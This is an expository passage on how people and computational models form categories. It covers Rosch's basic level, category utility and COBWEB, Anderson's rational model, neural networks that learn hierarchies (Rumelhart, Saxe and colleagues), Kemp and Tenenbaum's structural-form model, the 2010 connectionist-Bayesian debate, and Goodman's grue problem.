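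| Example | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Knowing that something is a chair tells you much more than knowing that it is furniture, while knowing that it is a kitchen chair adds little. Rosch and colleagues called the middle level basic. People describe nearly the same movements for using any chair, but hardly any movement that suits all furniture. When the experimenters averaged the outlines of two objects of the same basic kind, students could name the result 78% of the time. Students took an average of 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a chair, compared with 591 for furniture and 659 for the specific kind of chair. Three-year-olds who had to pick the two pictures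 that were "the same kind of thing" were right 99% of the time when the match was two cats or two cars, for example, but only 55% of the time when they had to match a cat with a fish.

The bottom row of the table was surprising because anthropologists had reported that people in traditional societies name plants and animals mainly at the level of oak or sparrow, but for these Californian students the basic categories were tree and bird. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert would divide things more finely. In 1991 James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested experts on birds and dogs, and found that they identified specific kinds in their own field as quickly as basic ones. So the basic level depends partly on what a person has learned to notice. Rosch proposed two principles behind it, that categories should give the most information for the least effort, and that certain features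 of the perceived world tend to occur together. She said these principles explained how categories form in a culture, not how a child learns them.

### Category utility

A program that is to find such categories needs a way to score them. Rosch and colleagues had used cue validity, which measures how strongly a feature such as feathers indicates a category. They saw a difficulty in treating it as an ordinary probability. Whatever is a bird is also an animal, so a feature can never indicate "bird" more strongly than "animal", and the most general category would always win. In 1985 Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a score that avoids this, category utility. It measures how much better someone can guess an item's features after learning its category:

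CU = (1/K) × Σₖ P(Cₖ) × [ΣᵢΣⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − ΣᵢΣⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)²]

Here K is the number of categories, P(Cₖ) is the share of items in category *k*, and Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ means that feature *i* has value *j*, for example that "flies" has the value "no". In *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987), the computer scientist Douglas Fisher explains the squares by supposing that someone guesses each value as often as it occurs. One of the four items flies, so they guess "flies" a quarter of the time and are right in a quarter of those cases, and guess "does not fly" three quarters of the time and are right in three quarters of those. Their chance of being right is (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625.

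With no information about an item, the expected number of correct guesses across all seven features is 4.5. If the item is known to be an animal, only flying and swimming are uncertain, and the expected number rises to 6. It is also 6 for plants. The gain is 1.5, and dividing by the number of categories, two, gives 0.75.

| Categories | Expected correct guesses out of 7 | Gain | Category utility |
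|---|---|---|---|
| Animals / plants | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Animals / oak / rose | 6.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Four single items | 7 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Canary and oak / salmon and rose | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One category | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without the division by K, putting each of the four items in its own category would score highest, because an item's name predicts its features perfectly. Gluck and Corter chose to divide by K, and that choice determines how much the score penalizes an extra category. The score also reproduces something like a basic level. *Overview of Basic Cobweb* (Fisher, 2024) gives a form of the score for a single category, which multiplies the gain by the category's share of the items. The result is 0 for living thing, 0.75 for animal and 0.625 for canary, so the middle level scores highest.

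### COBWEB

Average linkage needs all the data at the start, but an animal or a robot meets things one at a time. Fisher's program COBWEB builds its tree in that way. Each node of the tree stores how many items it contains and how many of them have each value of each feature. A new item starts at the top and moves down, and at each level the program tries four changes and makes the one with the highest category utility:

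- It can add the item to the existing category that suits it best.
- It can create a new category for the item.
- It can merge the two categories that suit the item best, and put the item in the result.
- It can split the best category, so that its subcategories move up a level.

Suppose the four items arrive in the order canary, oak, salmon, rose. The canary and oak become separate categories. Putting the salmon with the canary scores 0.78, giving it a new category scores 0.74, and putting it with the oak scores 0.44, so the salmon joins the canary. The rose joins the oak for the same reason, and the tree divides animals from plants.

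The program does worse if the order is canary, salmon, oak, rose. The canary and salmon start as separate categories, because a node with two items must divide them. The oak then gets its own category. The program could merge the canary and salmon at this point, but the oak would have to go in with them, leaving one category and a score of 0. The rose joins the oak, so the top level is canary, salmon and plants, which scores 0.67, although animals and plants would score 0.75. When a second canary arrives, its two best categories are canary and salmon, and the program merges them into a category of animals because merging scores 0.73 and leaving them apart scores 0.67.

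Merging and splitting reduce the effect of order but don't remove it, because the program changes the tree only around the newest item and never starts again. Fisher tested this on artificial data with one best partition and a worse one that the program could settle on. In 20 runs on each kind of data, COBWEB found the best partition more reliably when its advantage was larger. It got stuck mainly when the two were nearly equal, where the mistake made predictions only slightly worse. Making only local changes also keeps computation low, since the work of adding an item grows only with the logarithm of the number of items already in the tree.

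On real data, COBWEB found groups that people recognise. Fisher gave it US senators' votes on 14 issues in 1985, without their parties. At the top level it separated liberals from conservatives, and among the conservatives it found a group of eight Democrats, seven of them from the South, who mostly opposed budget cuts. None of these groups had a vote that all its members shared, so the groups were based on family resemblance. In 47 cases of soybean disease, described by 35 attributes, COBWEB rediscovered the four diseases that experts distinguish, though it needed three passes through the data. Here it also found something close to definitions, since five symptoms, such as tan lesions on the stem, occurred in every case of charcoal rot and in no other disease. The same procedure can therefore produce categories based on family resemblance or categories close to definitions, depending on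 the data.

Fisher then tested whether the tree could predict missing attributes of new cases. He added the diagnosis as one more attribute and had the program predict it. It was right 88% of the time after training on five cases and 100% after ten, compared with 36% for always guessing the most frequent disease. Averaged over all 36 attributes, the tree's predictions were 87% correct after training on half of the cases, compared with 74% for always guessing the most frequent value. The tree's advantage over this baseline was greatest for attributes that depend strongly on others, and for four attributes it did worse than the baseline. The perfect score for diagnosis is less surprising given that people tend to record the symptoms that help identify a disease.

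COBWEB has had many descendants. CLASSIT extended it to numerical features, and recent versions handle images and text and forget less when the data change. In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) compared a modern version with a neural network that has the same tree structure. The modern COBWEB scored 96.4% on handwritten digits and the network 96.3%, but on small colour photographs they scored 33.7% and 38.0%. Both were trained with class labels, so the figures measure how well a tree represents knowledge more than how well either system discovers categories.

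### Anderson's rational model

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in a 1991 paper what an ideal learner would do to predict the features of things if it assumed that those things fall into separate categories. He justified the assumption partly by pointing to biological species, whose features occur together because species do not interbreed.

In his model, each new item either joins an existing category or starts a new one, and the choice depends on two probabilities. One is how likely the item's features are, given the members the category already has. The other is how likely the item is to belong there before anyone looks at its features. This second probability depends on the coupling parameter *c*, the chance that any two items come from the same category. If the learner has seen *n* items and *nₖ* of them are in category *k*, the probabilities are:

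P(category *k*) = *c nₖ* / (1 − *c* + *c n*)

P(new category) = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *c n*)

A new item is therefore more likely to join a large category than a small one, and new categories become rarer as the number of items grows. With *c* at 0.5, the probability of a new category, before accounting for the item's features, is 50% for the second item and 1% for the hundredth.

The canary and the salmon show how the parameter *c* affects categorisation. A simple rule estimates a feature value's probability as the number of members that have it plus 1, divided by the number of members plus 2. In a category containing only the canary, each of the salmon's five matching values has a probability of 2/3 and each of its two mismatches 1/3, for a product of 0.0146. In a new category every value has a probability of 1/2, for a product of 0.0078. With *c* at 0.5, the salmon therefore joins the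 canary. An oak, with only three matches, would score 0.0037 and start a new category. If *c* is below about 0.35, even the salmon starts a new category, and if *c* is above about 0.68, the oak joins the canary.

With *c* at 0.5, the model divides the four items into animals and plants, even when they are presented in the order that led COBWEB to group them wrongly. It can still make mistakes on other data because it never revises an assignment. It predicts a missing feature by averaging over all the categories an item might belong to, weighted by their probabilities, and it treats a category's name as another feature. Anderson showed that the model matches many results from experiments on how people learn categories. The number of categories is not fixed in advance, but the choice of *c* builds in an assumption about how finely the world divides. Gluck and Corter's division by K has a similar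 effect, but *c* makes the assumption explicit and adjustable.

### A tree inside a neural network

Both COBWEB and Anderson's model start from a list of features. For photographs, those features are pixels, and a bird's pixels change when it turns its head. In *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery* (2025), Wang, Haarer and colleagues therefore trained a network to find features and categories together. The network turns an image into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the image from it, while also fitting the vectors into a tree of 2,047 nodes that splits in two at each of ten levels. Each node stands for a region of similar vectors, with a centre and a spread, and the program computes a parent's region as a weighted blend of its two children's. Wang and colleagues show that, under some approximations, training the network also increases a version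 of category utility, which measures how much information a node gives about the vectors in it.

The researchers trained the network without labels. They then used the labels of the training images to find which classes each node mostly contained, and used the nodes to classify new images. The table gives the percentage classified correctly. TreeVAE is an earlier network that grows a tree with one end node per class.

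| Images | COBWEB | TreeVAE | Deep taxonomic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88.2 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Items of clothing | 75.2 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 16.4 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| Photographs, 20 classes | 9.4 | 21.8 | 40.7 |

For the photographs, COBWEB worked on vectors from a separate network. Its 1987 principle works well on simple images but fails on complicated ones. The new network's lead over TreeVAE may be partly due to the scoring, since a tree with 2,047 nodes can match a set of labels more closely than one with ten or twenty. TreeVAE was better at keeping images of the same digit in the same branch (87.9 against 76.6), because the larger tree divided the digits by handwriting and put some 4s with 9s. But the larger tree could be reused for new categories without further training. The tree from the 20-class test sorted the same photographs into 100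 finer classes with 26.4% accuracy, while TreeVAE, trained afresh for the task, reached 12.0%.

Better features made far more difference than a better tree. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to vectors from DINOv2, a large network that had learned from unlabelled images, accuracy on the 100 classes rose to 88.7%. Another method reached 89.6% with the same vectors. Wang and colleagues also imposed more than Fisher had. They fixed the shape of the tree, and they admit that an evenly branching one may suit unbalanced data badly. For the photographs, they trained the network to give similar vectors to altered copies of one image, which imposes the assumption that the alterations do not matter.

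### The objection from theories

In 1985, before Anderson published his model, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin questioned whether similarity could explain categories. They pointed out that any two things are alike in endless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and are both in the solar system. Satosi Watanabe had proved a theorem to this effect in the 1960s. To say that two plums are more alike than a plum and a lawnmower, one must first decide which features count and how much. Murphy and Medin argued that people decide this using theories, meaning everyday explanations of how things work.

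On this view, people connect a bird's wings, feathers and light bones because all of them help it to fly, rather than just noticing that birds have these features. Some categories depend on explanation alone. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, the others may conclude that he is drunk, although almost no one would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people. Cladistics fits the argument well, since biologists relied on a theory of descent when they discounted the crocodile's resemblance to the lizard.

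Lance Rips, who had earlier tested Collins and Quillian's tree, supported this view with an experiment in 1989. He asked people to think of a round object whose size was halfway between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because pizzas can vary in size and the mint makes all quarters the same size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that the two judgements differed only when people had to think aloud. Otherwise, people categorized the object by similarity. It seems that explanations can overrule similarity, but that people do not always use them.

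Some defenders of similarity reply that perception already selects which features count. Robert Goldstone argued in 1994 that similarity is less arbitrary than the plum and lawnmower example suggests, because the eye and brain register shape and colour but not the property of being in the solar system. This answer works well for canaries and salmon, but less well for soybean diseases or Senate votes, where a person has to write the list of features. Murphy and Medin also left open where theories come from. If people learn them from experience, they must first have some ability to group experiences.

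A more technical reply uses category utility. A feature that all the items share, such as weighing less than a tonne, adds nothing to the score, just as "grows" adds nothing in the table of four. A feature that varies independently of the categories also adds nothing. Only features that go together affect the score, so it discards most of the useless similarities without any theory.

But features can go together for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose the four rows describe photographs, and someone adds columns for the day, the camera, the weather and the photographer. If Ann photographed the canary and the oak on a sunny Monday, and Ben photographed the salmon and the rose with another camera on a wet Tuesday, the best partition is canary and oak against salmon and rose. It scores 1.25, while animals against plants still scores 0.75. More photographs would not help. If Ann and Ben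 each photograph the other two subjects as well, under their usual conditions, sorting by photographer scores 1.0 and still beats sorting into animals and plants. The pattern is real, and someone studying photographers would want it, but a person who wants to know about living things ignores the four added columns because they have no effect on what kind of thing was photographed.

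## Neural networks and Bayesian models that discover a tree, 1986–2019

COBWEB always produces a tree because Fisher wrote it to build one. In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that had no procedure for forming categories. It learned about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 members each and 12 relations such as father and aunt. Given a person and a relation, the network had to name the relative. Hinton gave each person a separate input unit, so at the start no two people were more alike than any others, and he passed this information through a layer of only six units. After training, one of the six distinguished the English from the Italians, and others responded to a person's generation or branch of the family. These distinctions were not in the input, but they helped to predict relatives. Tested on four of the 104 facts that Hinton had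 held back from training, the network got all four right after one training run and three after another.

### Rumelhart's network

The psychologist David Rumelhart then applied a similar design to the plants and animals in Quillian's semantic network. His network has an input unit for each of eight living things, including the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and further inputs for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Its 36 outputs stand for attributes. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, describe how it learns:

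1. The program switches on one item and one relation, for example "canary" and "can".
2. The item's signal passes through a representation layer, joins the relation's signal in a hidden layer, and continues to the attributes.
3. The learning rule adjusts the connections towards the correct answers, in this case "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied this network in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*. At first, every item produced almost the same pattern in the representation layer. Then the patterns for plants separated from those for animals, later the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and finally the individual kinds from one another. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation. It happens because corrections for shared attributes add up. When the network fails to predict that the canary moves, the correction also improves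 its predictions for the robin and the salmon, whereas a correction for singing improves only its predictions for the canary.

Rogers and McClelland thought that children's concepts develop in the same order, and for the same reason. In 1993 Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough reported that infants of 9 to 11 months treated toy animals and toy vehicles as different kinds of thing, but did not separate dogs from fish. The evidence is mixed, since other experimenters found that infants of three or four months can learn to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. When the network's training data mentioned dogs more often than other animals, it went through a period of calling a goat a dog, a kind of mistake that young children also make.

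The network's hidden layer represents items differently depending on the relation being asked about, whereas a fixed tree relates two items in the same way every time. When the relation is "can", the hidden layer represents all the plants similarly, because growing is the only thing they do. The network can also learn to rely more on shape than colour for one kind of thing and the reverse for another. Some psychologists had taken this ability in children as evidence of innate knowledge about particular domains.

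Rogers and McClelland used the same network to explain semantic dementia, a disease in which damage to the temporal lobes gradually destroys people's knowledge of words and things. Patients lose specific knowledge first. One patient, whom John Hodges and colleagues followed for about 18 months, at first named a picture of a swan correctly, later called it a bird, and finally called it an animal. This pattern is hard to explain with Quillian's network, where a search for facts about swans starts at the "swan" node, so damage to that node should make the general facts unreachable too. Elizabeth Warrington had suggested in 1975 that people search such a tree from the top down, which would solve this problem.

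Rogers and McClelland imitated the disease by adding random noise to the network's connections. A little noise is enough to make the canary's representation resemble the robin's, because the two were already similar. The network then gets the canary's name and singing wrong, but still outputs that it is a bird and can fly. The network confuses the canary with an oak only when much more noise is added. Patients could therefore lose specific knowledge before general knowledge even if the brain does not store general knowledge somewhere less vulnerable to damage.

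### The modes of a table

These simulations showed that the network learns broad distinctions first, but not which properties of the data cause this. Saxe and colleagues answered that question by simplifying the network until they could solve the equations for its learning exactly. Their network has no relation inputs and no category names. It is linear, so each unit only adds up the signals it receives, weighted by connection strength.

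The solution depends on the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a table as a sum of simpler tables. Each simpler table, called a mode, combines a pattern across the items with a pattern across the features. The singular value, *s*, measures the mode's strength. The canary, salmon, oak and rose, with their seven features, give four modes. The last column shows how many passes through the four items the network needs to learn half of each mode, if the learning rate is 0.01 and every mode starts with a strength of 0.0001.

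| Mode | Features with the largest role | Singular value | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Grows | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 190 |
| Animals against plants | Moves, has roots | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 280 |
| Canary against salmon | Flies, swims | 1 | 460 |
| Oak against rose | Has bark, has petals | 1 | 460 |

One can check the singular values by counting shared features. Each item has three features, shares two with its closest relative, and shares one with each of the other two items. For the first mode, these numbers add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, the items on the opposite side count negatively, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and it is the same for one plant against the other. The singular values are the square roots of these four sums. The last three sums, 3, 1 and 1, are also the shares of the variation that dimensionality reduction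 found in the same table.

The modes add up to the original entries. For example, the entry for whether the salmon flies is 0. The first mode contributes 0.25 because one item in four flies. The second adds 0.25 because flying is more common among animals than among living things in general. The third subtracts 0.5 because the canary, not the salmon, is the animal that flies, which brings the total to 0.

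### Why the strongest mode comes first

A mode reaches the network's output through two sets of connections, one into the middle layer and one out of it. If the first set carries the mode with strength *c* and the second with strength *d*, its overall strength is *a* = *cd*. The learning rule changes each set in proportion to the strength of the other and to the remaining error. If *c* and *d* start out equal, it follows that

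da/dt = 2λa(s − a)

where λ is the learning rate and *t* counts passes through the data. Growth is slow while *a* is close to zero, because each set of connections is too weak to help the other. It speeds up as both get stronger, and slows down again as *a* approaches *s* and the error disappears. Starting from a small strength *a₀*, the mode follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2λst) / (e^(2λst) − 1 + s/a₀)

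A mode grows from a small value ε to *s* − ε in a time of about (1/λ*s*) × ln(*s*/ε). The logarithm varies little between modes, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. For the four modes, 1/*s* is 0.38, 0.58, 1 and 1.

Learning in stages needs the middle layer, even though that layer adds nothing to what a linear network can compute. In a network that connects items directly to features, the strength of a mode grows at a rate proportional to *s* − *a* alone, and all four modes are half learned after about 69 passes. This network learns the table faster but never passes through a stage where it knows only about animals and plants.

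Saxe and colleagues extended the result to larger trees by generating data through an imitation of evolution. Each feature starts at the top of a tree as yes or no and has a small chance of flipping along each branch down. In such data, broader distinctions always have larger singular values, so a network with a middle layer must learn them first. With regular branching, learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies related reasoning to words.

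The proof assumes that learning is gradual, that the items do not resemble one another at the input, and that the connections start out very weak. It therefore describes a learner that knows almost nothing, unlike a four-year-old who hears about a new animal. Saxe and colleagues also say that their linear network cannot explain dementia or the way the meaning of a question changes with context, for which Rogers and McClelland needed the more complicated version.

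### False beliefs on the way to true ones

Because the network learns the modes at different times, it can make predictions that nothing in its training data supports. After it has learned that the salmon is an animal, but before it has separated the salmon from the canary, its prediction that the salmon flies rises to about 0.43, then falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it with children's claims that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them and they cannot have observed.

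The learning rule never increases the total error over the whole table. Learning the animal mode improves so many predictions that this total falls even while the prediction about whether salmon can fly temporarily gets worse. In a network without a middle layer, the same prediction moves steadily towards its correct value. So a child who starts believing something false without meeting any false evidence may still be learning gradually from experience, which some psychologists had thought was ruled out. But the child may instead have reasoned, for example, that worms have bones because they are animals and animals have bones.

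The theory also predicts how children extend new facts. If someone tells the network that canaries have some unfamiliar property, it expects the property in other items to the extent that their representations resemble the canary's. Applying the formula of Saxe and colleagues to the four items gives these predictions:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
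| Also animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Young children do tend to extend a property such as being warm-blooded to a wide range of things, and older children are more selective. A related formula predicts the other properties of a new item from one familiar feature. If the fully trained network learns only that a "blick" can move, it predicts growing at 0.79, flying and swimming at 0.5 each, and having roots at −0.21. These guesses are sensible, but everything in the table that moves also grows, so an ontology with that rule would conclude by inheritance that the blick grows, whereas the network only leans towards that conclusion.

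### Which categories a network can find

Rosch had described good categories as groups of items that share many features with one another and few with outsiders. Her critics replied that this is circular, because one must know the members to tell which features matter, and know the features to tell which items are members. The network learns the categories and their important features together, because a mode contains a pattern over items and a pattern over features, and each strengthens the other during learning.

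Saxe and colleagues also worked out how large a category must be before a network can find it among irrelevant data. Suppose that *Kₒ* items out of *Nₒ* belong to a category with *K_f* characteristic features out of *N_f*. These features occur with probability *p* in members, and everything else in the table occurs with probability *q*. The coherence of the category is

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

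and a category with a coherence of 1 or less is not learnable by this network. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26 and the network can detect it, although a person looking at the table would see nothing. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, and the network misses it completely.

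A division can be coherent without being relevant. In the photograph example, suppose the photographer, camera, day and weather each add two columns, such as "taken by Ann" and "taken by Ben". The mode that separates Ann's pictures from Ben's has a singular value of 3, while the one that separates animals from plants stays at √3, so the network learns the photographers first and the animals and plants later. It learns both divisions, whereas COBWEB can use only one of them for the top level of its tree.

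The basic level is harder for the theory to explain. In data from a simple branching tree, the broadest categories always have the largest singular values, yet Rosch's students identified a chair as a chair faster than as furniture. Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can have the largest values if its categories differ more sharply than the simple tree allows, for example if a bird and a fish are less alike than two unrelated things. They add that experiments on the basic level mostly test naming, at an age when people have long since learned the earliest distinctions. Both suggestions are plausible, but the first needs measurements of how alike real birds and fish are, which the theory does not provide.

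### Choosing between a tree, a ring and a grid

A linear network can learn data shaped like a ring as easily as data shaped like a tree, but its output doesn't identify which form the data has. In *The discovery of structural form* (2008), Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum presented a model that does identify the form. They compared this task to the work of scientists. For centuries, Europeans arranged living things in a single line from the lowest to the most perfect, until Linnaeus proposed a tree in 1735. Kemp points out in *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2008) that standard methods such as average linkage cannot make such a discovery, because each assumes one form in advance.

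The model includes eight forms: partition (separate clusters), chain, order, ring, hierarchy, tree, grid and cylinder. Six of them are generated by graph grammars, which are rules for replacing one node with two, starting from a single node that contains all the items. For a partition, the new nodes have no link between them. For a chain, the new nodes are linked to each other, and each is linked to one of the old node's neighbours. For a tree, both are linked to a new branching point. A grid combines two chains, and a cylinder combines a chain with a ring.

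To choose among the results, the model applies Bayes' rule, which says how to weigh prior expectations against data:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

*F* is the form, *S* is a particular structure of that form, such as one specific tree, and *D* is the data. All forms start out equally probable. P(S | F) is lower for structures with more nodes. P(D | S) is high if items that are close together in the structure have similar features. A program searches for the best structure of each form and then compares them.

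Bayes' rule also favours simple forms, without any special instruction. Every chain is also a grid one item wide. With four items in separate nodes, there are 12 possible chains, if an order and its reverse count as one. There are 15 grids, because the items can also form a square in three ways. If all structures of the same form are equally likely, each chain has a probability of 1/12 as a chain and 1/15 as a grid. So when a chain fits the data as well as any grid does, the model gives the chain form a higher probability. Lake and Gureckis, in *Probabilistic graphical models*, reproduce this argument along with the structures that Kemp and Tenenbaum found.

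| Data | Form chosen |
|---|---|
| Biological features of 33 animals | Tree |
| Votes of 13 Supreme Court justices | Chain |
| People's judgements of how similar pure colours are | Ring |
| Images of faces, compared by their pixels | Grid |
| Distances between 35 cities | Cylinder |
| Dominance in a troop of monkeys | Order |
| Friendships among prisoners | Partition |

The chain of justices runs from liberals such as Marshall to conservatives such as Thomas. The colours show that a form belongs to the data and not necessarily to the things described. Wavelengths of light lie on a line, with red and violet at opposite ends, but the colours form a ring because people find red and violet similar.

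The model can also switch structures as it receives more data, from separate clusters when it has only a few features per animal to a tree when it has more. Holyoak (2008), in *Induction as model selection*, a commentary on the paper, calls this perhaps the most striking demonstration of the model's flexibility and notes that children's word meanings develop in a similar way. Children first seem to allow each object a single label and only later accept that a chihuahua is also a dog and an animal. COBWEB could not adapt in this way. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model can, but only by comparing complete structures against all the data, which would be hard for a child.

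Holyoak asks in whose mind the structure is supposed to exist. Primatologists can draw the dominance order of a troop, but the monkeys probably have no such diagram in their heads. He also observes that scientists sometimes need a form that nobody has listed. Kepler tried a circle and then an oval for the orbit of Mars before settling on an ellipse, and a rough physical idea of how the sun moves the planets helped him find it. Cities lie on a sphere, but the model's list of forms has no sphere, so the model fitted them to a cylinder, on which places near the North Pole can be far apart even when they are close on the globe.

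### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published articles by the two camps side by side. *Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater et al., 2010), which Kemp and Tenenbaum co-wrote, argued for starting with the problem that a mind has to solve, working out what an ideal learner would conclude, and then asking how brains might approximate it. McClelland, Rogers and five others argued that structure in thought results from simpler processes that do not themselves contain it. They compared it to an anthill. No ant has a plan for the elaborate passages, which are a by-product of ants moving grains of dirt when certain gases build up in the nest.

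Proponents of neural networks and of Bayesian models agreed that people learn from statistical regularities but disagreed about what learning consists of. McClelland and colleagues argued that the Bayesian models assume a learner's goal is to pick the correct structure from a list. If children aren't doing that, they argued, calculating the best way to do it explains nothing about them. They also objected to the lists. Hawks, sharks and wolves share features because they are predators, and their prey share others, but a tree that puts birds, fish and mammals on separate branches can't represent these similarities. They called the Bayesian approach an "ill-fitting procrustean bed" for knowledge of this kind. A neural network can represent a blend of several structures without having to choose one.

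Griffiths and colleagues thought that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, were the ones who had settled too much in advance. Connectionists commit themselves to graded representations and slow learning from errors because of a particular view of how brains work. A Bayesian modeller can try out a tree, a ring or a set of rules and see which best explains what people infer. Griffiths and colleagues also said that connectionists often treat higher-level explanations as mere approximations to the true explanation, which describes mechanisms.

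The two groups disagreed most directly about how fast concepts can change. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that hearing that dolphins are mammals and not fish can reorganise what a person believes about dolphins at once. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorise such a sentence immediately, but that deeper reorganisation takes years and leaves contradictory beliefs in place. Rapid change is difficult for their networks because fast training on new facts can erase old ones. In response, they cited a proposal that the brain has a second, faster memory system in the hippocampus.

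*Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009), the work that McClelland and colleagues were criticising, partly answers the complaint about predators. It used four models with different structures for different questions, including one based on a taxonomy and one based on causal links. If someone learns that salmon carry a disease, for example, a food web is a better guide than a taxonomy to whether bears will catch it. But the modellers, not the program, chose the structure for each question, whereas Rumelhart's network learned to change which items it represented as similar depending on the relation.

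Some experiments suggest that people do both. McClelland and colleagues cite one in which people learned which events predicted others. People could reason correctly about causes when they had plenty of time to make predictions, but when they had to respond very quickly to the same events, they seemed to learn by small adjustments, as a network does. Murphy and colleagues' experiments with memorised hierarchies suggest the same. This evidence favours the networks as models of everyday knowledge of animals. The Bayesian models are more convincing for deliberate reasoning, including the kind that produced the Linnaean tree.

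### What the designers supplied

Neither kind of model started with nothing, and what each was given affects how far its categories count as emergent.

| System | Supplied in advance | Left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart's network | Items, relations and attributes, including the names of categories | How similar the items are, for each relation |
| Network of Saxe and colleagues | Items and features | The modes, their strengths and their order |
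| Kemp and Tenenbaum's 2008 model | Features, similarities or relations, and eight forms | Which form fits, and the particular structure |

McClelland and colleagues correctly say that their model does not need possible structures to be specified in advance. But Rumelhart's training data included the statements that a canary is a bird and an animal. The network treated these category names like any other attributes, and they would have grouped the animals together even without other shared attributes. Its tree is therefore not good evidence that categories can form without labels. The simpler network provides better evidence, because it separates animals from plants using a table that contains no category names.

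Even there, the separation of animals from plants depends on two columns, "moves" and "has roots". If one deletes them, every item still has a feature of its own and all of them still grow, but the singular values become √5, 1, 1 and 1, and no mode for animals against plants stands out from the rest. Whoever decided that a canary's hopping and a salmon's swimming are both "moving" had already noticed something that animals have in common. The network also received each item already identified, with a unit that always stood for "canary", whereas a child has to work out that the yellow thing on the branch and the yellow thing in flight are the same kind of bird.

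It is unclear how much the network itself contributes, because the singular value decomposition of a small table gives the same categories without training a network. McClelland (2010) quotes the nineteenth-century writer George Lewes, for whom something is emergent only if it cannot be reduced to the sum or difference of the forces that produce it. The finished linear network does not obviously qualify, since its predictions are a sum of modes that were already in the data. The stages of its development are a better candidate, because they come from two sets of connections multiplying each other's effects, and neither the table nor a network without a middle layer has such stages.

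Kemp and Tenenbaum also supplied the kinds of structure their model could use. A list containing only trees would have decided the form of the structure in advance, while a list of every possible diagram would have decided almost nothing. Their list of eight forms is somewhere in between, and Holyoak notes that the forms themselves could come from a more general grammar. Kemp also concedes that the model looks for a single best structure, although the same animals might need a taxonomy for their anatomy and a different arrangement for their ecology.

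Tenenbaum later helped develop a model that does not need the list. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes the earlier model's assumptions as a strong inductive bias and replaces them with a preference for diagrams with few links. The new model can produce any network of connections among the items. It still produces something like a tree for animals and a ring for colours, and it can also describe domains whose shape has no name. The Bayesian approach thus assumes nearly as little structure as the emergentist one, but both still begin with features or similarity judgements that people provided.

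## Why data alone do not fix the categories

Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have given several arguments against the idea that a learner with enough data could do without features or similarity judgements from people. Most of these arguments show only that a learner needs some preference among categories before it sees any data. Jerry Fodor went further and concluded that the learner must already have the concepts themselves.

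### Goodman's emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which generalisations an observation supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates the question with two cases. If a piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does. If a man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must come from their predicates, the descriptions they apply to things.

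Goodman then invented the predicate *grue*. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue, and the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after the date should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Collecting more emeralds before the date doesn't help, because every green one is also grue, and once the date has passed, anyone can define a similar predicate with a later date.

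"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a date, and Rudolf Carnap had proposed excluding predicates that refer to particular times or places. But whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem odd to them.

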